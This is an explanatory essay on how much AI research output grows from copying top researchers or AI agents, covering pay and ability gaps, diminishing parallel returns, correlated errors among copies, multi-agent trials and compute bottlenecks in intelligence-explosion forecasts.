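A laboratory can copy several people or models instead of one. In the bell-curve example, copying 100 originals raises output 33-fold, about half as much as copying only the best person. The difference is smaller when the laboratory can't tell exactly who is best, with output rising 18-fold from 100 originals and 26-fold from one. Using several originals also protects the laboratory against having picked the wrong one.

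Few people are equally good at everything that research requires. Epoch AI notes that some AI researchers are good at running large groups of processors, while others are better at engineering or at inventing algorithms. Suppose that output is the product of eight abilities, as Shockley proposed, and that a researcher is twice as good as average at seven of them but has a tenth of the average ability at the eighth. This researcher and each copy would produce about 13 times as much as the average researcher (2^7 × 0.1). If a colleague of average ability took over the eighth task, the researcher would produce 128 times as much as average, before subtracting the colleague's time. A laboratory full of copies might therefore gain more from adding one average researcher than from adding a hundred more copies.

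AI systems may well have such gaps. The forecast *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats coding separately from research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Its first milestone is an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. AI matches the research taste of the best human researcher only at a later stage. Copies of the first system would carry out experiments faster, but people might still have to decide which ones were worth running.

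### What do very high salaries show?

Pay might seem like good evidence that the best AI researchers are far better than the rest. Epoch AI roughly estimates that postdoctoral researchers earn about $50,000 a year, while the superstars at leading laboratories earn more than $30 million, about 600 times as much. The superstars also earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues at those laboratories. Meta has reportedly offered packages of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI.

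Epoch AI argues that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay, so these gaps may overstate how much better it would be to copy a top researcher than an average one. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and a greater quantity of work cannot easily replace better work. For example, few people would claim that Taylor Swift sings several times as well as other extremely popular singers, but she earned an estimated $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while several of them earned between $5 million and $25 million.

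The same can happen in an AI laboratory. Suppose its models bring in $20 billion a year, and the best candidate to head a project would raise that by 1 per cent, while the second best would raise it by 0.9 per cent. The best candidate is 11 per cent better but would bring in an extra $20 million a year. Laboratories are also racing one another, so even a small lead may be very valuable.

Epoch AI gives two further reasons for top researchers' high pay, and neither would apply well to copies. Top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies haven't run. A company needs to learn those results only once, so the hundredth copy of a researcher would add no knowledge of them. Many top researchers also manage teams, and a hundred copies would need a hundred teams to manage.

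The superstar effect depends on quantity being a poor substitute for quality, which also limits the value of copying a superstar. Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all learn from the same two. Copies of the superstar would likewise all learn from the same three.

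High salaries are weak evidence of a heavy tail in research ability, because a pay gap of 100 to one could come from an ability gap of two to one. They do show that laboratories value the best researchers highly, which is a good reason to copy those researchers instead of average ones.

### How far ahead are the best AI researchers?

Published estimates of the gap in ability are much smaller than the gap in pay. AI 2027, an earlier forecast from the group that built the AI Futures model, estimated that a company's best researchers have about three times the research taste of its median researcher. In the AI Futures model, someone three standard deviations above the median has about 3.7 times the median researcher's taste.

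In a survey for AI 2027, answers from researchers at AI laboratories implied that a laboratory staffed entirely by top researchers would be about 6.25 times as productive as one staffed entirely by median researchers, but only about 2.5 times as productive as a real laboratory. A real laboratory already has some top researchers, who can choose the research directions for everyone else, so replacing the rest of the staff with copies of them would gain less than a comparison of individual researchers suggests.

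These figures are mostly guesses. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and the rest on intuition. Such guesses are common in this field. A critic of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that half of the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees.

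In the citation data of Sinatra and colleagues, an increase of one standard deviation in a scientist's personal factor multiplies impact per paper by about 1.6, so a scientist three standard deviations above average has about four times the typical impact. That is close to 3.7, but citations and research taste differ, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

Estimates for AI that is better than any human are even less certain. The AI Futures model defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median. If the best human is three standard deviations above the median, this AI is nine above it. Multiplying by 3.7 for every three standard deviations gives 3.7^3, or about 50 times the median researcher's taste. No human is that far above the median, so the calculation can't be checked against real researchers, and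 in the model, improvements in taste eventually reach a limit.

A narrower spread of ability makes copying less of an advantage. If three standard deviations of ability multiplied a person's output by 3.7 across the whole pool of a million people, hiring the next 90,000 would raise total output 6.8-fold instead of 4.2-fold, and making 90,000 copies of the best person would raise it 23-fold instead of 70-fold.

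## How much does each further copy add?

Each further copy of a researcher probably adds less than the one before, even though all the copies are equally good. Older economic studies imply that a hundredfold increase in research effort makes progress 1.6 to 13 times as fast. Copies can repeat one another's work, make the same mistakes and wait for the same computers, and some steps of a project cannot begin until others have finished.

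### The parallel exponent

The parallel exponent, λ, combines all these losses into one number, so that n equal researchers make progress n^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 0.5, a hundred copies make progress ten times as fast as one, and doubling that speed takes another 300 copies. Price's claim about eminent scientists is also a square-root rule, but here talent isn't diluted, because all the copies are equally able.

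| λ | Speed with 10 copies | Speed with 100 copies | Speed with 10,000 copies | What the 100th copy adds, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 25 | 630 | 18% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100% |

A low exponent can also reduce the advantage of copying over hiring. In the bell-curve example, growing a field tenfold by hiring raised quality-weighted effort 4.2-fold, while growing it tenfold by copying every member raised that effort tenfold. If λ is 0.5 and applies to quality-weighted effort, progress becomes 2.0 times as fast with hiring and 3.2 times as fast with copying, so the advantage of copying shrinks from a factor of 2.4 to 1.5. But if the losses depend only on the number of researchers, not their quality, the advantage stays at 2.4.

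### Estimates from patents and economic growth

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of the exponent by Pakes and Griliches, Hall and colleagues, Kortum, Gong and colleagues, and Abdih and Joutz. The first three studies, from the 1980s and 1990s, compared research spending with the number of patents. For example, if twice the spending goes with 23 per cent more patents, the exponent is 0.3, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. The last two fitted models of economic growth to data from whole countries.

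| Study | Estimated exponent | Effect of 100 times the research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pakes and Griliches (1984) | 0.56 | 13-fold |
| Hall and colleagues (1988) | 0.16 to 0.34 | 2.1-fold to 4.8-fold |
| Kortum (1992, 1993) | 0.12 to 0.30 | 1.7-fold to 4.0-fold |
| Gong and colleagues (2004) | 0.10 to 0.48 | 1.6-fold to 9.1-fold |
| Abdih and Joutz (2006) | 0.21 | 2.6-fold |

Sequeira and Neves later reviewed such estimates and also found fairly strong diminishing returns, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Economists call this "stepping on toes", because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way.

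These figures may be too low for copies. When a company doubles its research budget, part of the money goes to higher pay and part to less able recruits, and both lower the measured exponent. Copying avoids the drop in ability, but copies may duplicate more work than people do because they are more alike.

Estimates based on long-run growth have a different weakness. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a standard equation for the growth rate of technology:

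growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Technology grows at a steady rate only if λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A, so we can infer only the ratio of λ to β from historical growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a β of 3.1 for the whole economy, an estimate calculated with λ set to 1. If λ were 0.5, the same growth rates would give a β of about 1.55.

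*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes a ratio of 1.25 from studies of software. It combines this with an assumed λ of 0.4, which makes the other exponent 0.32. A λ of 1 and a second exponent of 0.8 would fit the ratio equally well. A hundred equal researchers would at first make progress 6.3 times as fast as one in the first case, and 100 times as fast in the second. (*GATE* also uses a λ of 0.14 in a related calculation, which would bring the figure down to 1.9.)

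### A ceiling on useful parallel work

If λ stays constant, enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the Epoch AI economist Trammell (2026) finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

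He proposes that research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. This technology includes anything that helps researchers divide up a project, coordinate the parts and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would be an example, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once instead of taking turns on the real production line.

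Suppose current tools can use at most 1,000 copies, and λ is 0.5 up to that limit. A thousand copies then make progress 32 times as fast as one. A million copies are no faster than a thousand, although under the simple power rule they would be 1,000 times as fast as one.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a ceiling. First, some calculations in training a model must wait for earlier ones, so extra computers allow more training runs at once but do not shorten each run. Second, a million AI researchers each need a separate useful task, and they have to learn from one another's results.

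A company also can't avoid the problem by trying every possible version of a model at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1. Storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

The ceiling matters most for a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve AI software, so that the same computers can run more of them. Many models of this loop predict an explosion, meaning that progress keeps accelerating. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

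| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The explosion goes ahead as in the standard models |
| Faster than technology in general, but more slowly than research effort | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

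Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, the estimates from patents come from fields below their ceilings and cannot show where those ceilings are.

He also expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because they start with the same knowledge and can easily share code and experimental records. This could raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. He thinks their similarity severely limits them at present, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies might eventually train AI researchers to think more differently from one another than people do.

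Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more confident of an explosion. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. But Trammell argues that economists' models have so far left out parallelization technology, and that automating more tasks does not by itself make it possible to do them at the same time.

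Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the ceiling. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents (programs that can work through a long task by themselves) the same problem and the same amount of time. The problem could be training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Because every group would start from the same point, the comparison would separate the losses caused by parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

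METR (2026) provides a rough human benchmark for this problem. It estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train the model as fast as possible, costs about $2,500 in human labour. METR wants to find the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. That comparison would show the returns to copies only if the agents' larger budgets paid for more agents rather than longer runs.

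### Copies that make the same mistakes

Suppose a laboratory asks n copies to estimate how promising a project is, and takes the average. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average is 1/n of the variance of a single estimate. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of ρ, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of it. The n copies are therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

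independent ones. The statistician Leslie Kish used this correction for surveys in which people from the same area give similar answers, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies it to teams of AI agents. As n grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of only 0.1, no number of copies is worth more than ten independent researchers.

| Correlation, ρ | Value of 10 copies | Value of 100 copies | Value of 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
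|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a test of groups of 5, 10, 20 and 40 forecasting agents, all running the same language model. The agents' correlation was about 0.7, and groups of every size were equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Group accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 per cent, no better than a single agent's.

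Using different models helped somewhat. The correlation between agents from four model families was 0.40, which raises the upper limit from 1.4 to 2.5. Much of the similarity seems to come from the training step that teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. In one comparison, this step raised the correlation by 0.46, though the model had been guessing almost at random beforehand. These were small models making forecasts, so the figures may not apply to stronger models doing research.

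AI agents also tend to suggest similar research projects. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined proposals from separate groups of agents on 20 machine learning topics, with 50 proposals per topic. Each set of 50 scored only about three on an estimate of the number of distinct ideas. The score rose from 3.09 for groups of three agents to 3.32 for groups of seven, an increase of 7.4 per cent. It depends on how a computer measures the similarity of two texts, so the exact number means little, but larger groups clearly added few new ideas.

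*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) likewise found that outputs overlapped more as the number of agents grew. Agents given different roles and characters overlapped less and performed better.

### The best of many attempts

The limit of 1/ρ applies when copies vote or average their opinions. But in some research, only the best result matters. If a hundred copies each try to design a faster program, the laboratory can use the fastest program.

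How much the hundredth attempt helps depends on how widely the results vary. The next table compares the best of n independent attempts with a typical single attempt under three distributions: a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the lognormal distribution of luck in the citation data of Sinatra and colleagues, and a power law with an exponent of 3.

| Attempts | Bell curve | Lognormal | Power law |
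|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times | 4.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 1.4 times | 11 times | 8.5 times |
| 1,000 | 1.5 times | 22 times | 27 times |
| 10,000 | 1.6 times | 39 times | 85 times |

If results follow a bell curve, attempts beyond the first few dozen add little. Under the power law, the best result keeps growing roughly as the square root of the number of attempts, so 10,000 copies find something about ten times as good as 100 copies do. Copying is therefore most useful for research with heavy-tailed results.

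Correlation reduces the benefit of extra copies less when only the best result counts than when the results are averaged. If results follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the best of 100 copies is about as good as the best of 70 independent researchers. With a correlation of 0.7, it is about as good as the best of seven.

This assumes that the laboratory can tell which result is best. If it picks one of the hundred results at random, it gains nothing from the other 99. A laboratory can time a program in seconds, but the value of a new theory may take years to become clear.

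### Trials with up to a hundred agents

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to the experiment that Trammell proposed. Wang and colleagues compared different ways of using up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing proofs that a computer can check. Every agent ran the same small language model for 12 hours, and a program scored its work.

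When the agents worked separately, the gains soon flattened. The best of 20 agents achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the improvement that about 100 agents brought, depending on the task. The best of 50 achieved at least 81 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tried large teams of agents on four tasks, letting team members read one another's notes on a shared forum. Scores rose at first as teams grew, but fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 agents. On two of the tasks, a team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Agents often copied a teammate's best solution, which helped small teams but led large ones to settle on a single approach too early.

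Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8 to 30 per cent, and beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks. On one of the mathematical tasks, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best of the ten teams scored 55. Averaged over all the tasks, the advantage of teams over separate agents grew from 10 per cent with ten agents to 27 per cent with 100.

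The returns to copies therefore depend heavily on how a laboratory organises them, as Trammell's idea of parallelization technology suggests. On all three tasks that Wang and colleagues report, teams in which one agent assigned work to the other nine did worse than agents working separately, because the workers had to wait for the manager.

Extra copies were sometimes more useful than extra time. On one task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score by only 0.7 points, from 52.0 to 52.7. Giving the extra six hours to a second agent in the same team raised the average by 5.4 points.

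Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Its scores were high but varied little between runs, so further runs didn't add much. For a single problem, copying a consistently good researcher may add less than copying an erratic one.

The evidence on large teams is thin, with only one to five runs at each size. In the teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, which may have contributed to the fall in scores. Every agent in the trial also worked on the same problem. A laboratory with a hundred unrelated problems could give one to each copy, and the returns might not flatten in the same way.

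*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared spending a fixed budget on one agent with splitting it among four. The trial therefore measured the benefit of dividing the work, not of adding resources. Four separate agents improved the average result by 21 per cent in a programming contest, 14 per cent in speeding up a program and 10 per cent in an optimisation problem. They had no advantage in improving the training of a small language model, which was the task closest to AI research.

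Progress slowed in all these groups as the agents built up a long record of earlier attempts and made ever smaller changes. In the programming contest, four agents that had stopped making much progress improved the result by 1.9 per cent in another round. When Tan and colleagues erased the agents' records and kept only the best solution so far, the same number of further attempts improved it by 7.0 per cent at about half the cost. So part of the slowdown came from how the agents worked, not from a lack of improvements left to find.

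Some other trials are harder to interpret:

- *AI-Supervisor* (2026) compared one, three, five and seven agents searching for gaps in existing research. Three agents had the highest average score for quality, and seven did slightly worse. The system kept only gaps on which several agents agreed, so extra agents acted more as critics than as additional researchers.
- *AutoScientists* (2026) had several teams of agents improve the training of a language model. They needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. This is good evidence that they chose better experiments, but the comparison did not vary the number of agents step by step.
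- *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each agent its own robot and found that larger groups learned a task in much less time. Every extra agent brought an extra robot, so the trial can't separate the value of a copy from the value of its equipment.
- In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents spent days improving one language model and converged on a single collection of training data. Its agents, too, narrowed their search when they worked together.

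### Too few computers for the experiments

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. If a laboratory has a thousand copies but can run only ten large experiments at a time, most of the copies may have to wait.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for instance by designing better experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage sets an upper limit on progress. The table shows the effect of adding copies while computing power for experiments stays fixed. The calculation weights researchers and computing power equally and sets λ to 1, so none of the loss comes from duplicated work.

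| σ | Speed with 100 times the researchers | Speed with 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 3,200 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and researchers can replace each other fairly easily.

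But AI models also became much larger, so an experiment on a model close to the largest size required more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by the number of such experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra copies would add nothing unless the company could also run more experiments.

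The data can't settle which estimate is right. There were only 27 observations, and the staff numbers included people who did no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for the computing power used in experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

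Better software could partly relieve the shortage. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that improved algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for training. For an image-recognition system trained to a given standard, it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. A laboratory could then run more experiments on the same computers. In Whitfill and Wu's second model this helps less, because companies are assumed to use the saved computing power to train larger models, so they still can't run more experiments near the largest size.

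Running the copies also takes up computers. Suppose σ is 1, researchers and experiments have equal weight, and a laboratory divides its computers equally between copies and experiments. If it then gives nine tenths of the computers to the copies, it can run 1.8 times as many copies, but progress slows by 40 per cent because there are too few experiments.

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine a similar shortage. Every employee of an AI company would have 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much mental work in total. The company would have enough extra computing power to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate. The researchers thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times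 as fast.

If we treat the 900-fold increase as 900 equal researchers, these answers correspond to an exponent between 0.10 and 0.44, close to the range from the older economic studies. But duplication can't be the main reason for the low figures. Even one copy per employee would think 30 times as fast, without any need to divide up the work, and the highest estimate was only 20. Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run.

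They disagreed about how much it would help to plan experiments better. One thought that people already choose experiments well, and that random variation in the results limits how much anyone could improve on their choices. Another suspected that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so AI researchers might find more of the best ones. Small experiments need little compute, and copies could write the code for many more of them, but some methods work only in large models.

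The interviews took place in March 2024. Forethought found the five researchers through personal contacts and thinks they are more representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress than of the field as a whole.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has made AI research about 9 per cent more productive. In their model, progress would keep accelerating by itself only if the figure were at least 15 per cent. They call the calculation rough and think the true figure has been rising.

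This estimate concerns better models, so it can't show what a company would gain by running more copies of the same one. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Such figures would replace the assumption about experiments that most weakens Whitfill and Wu's estimates.
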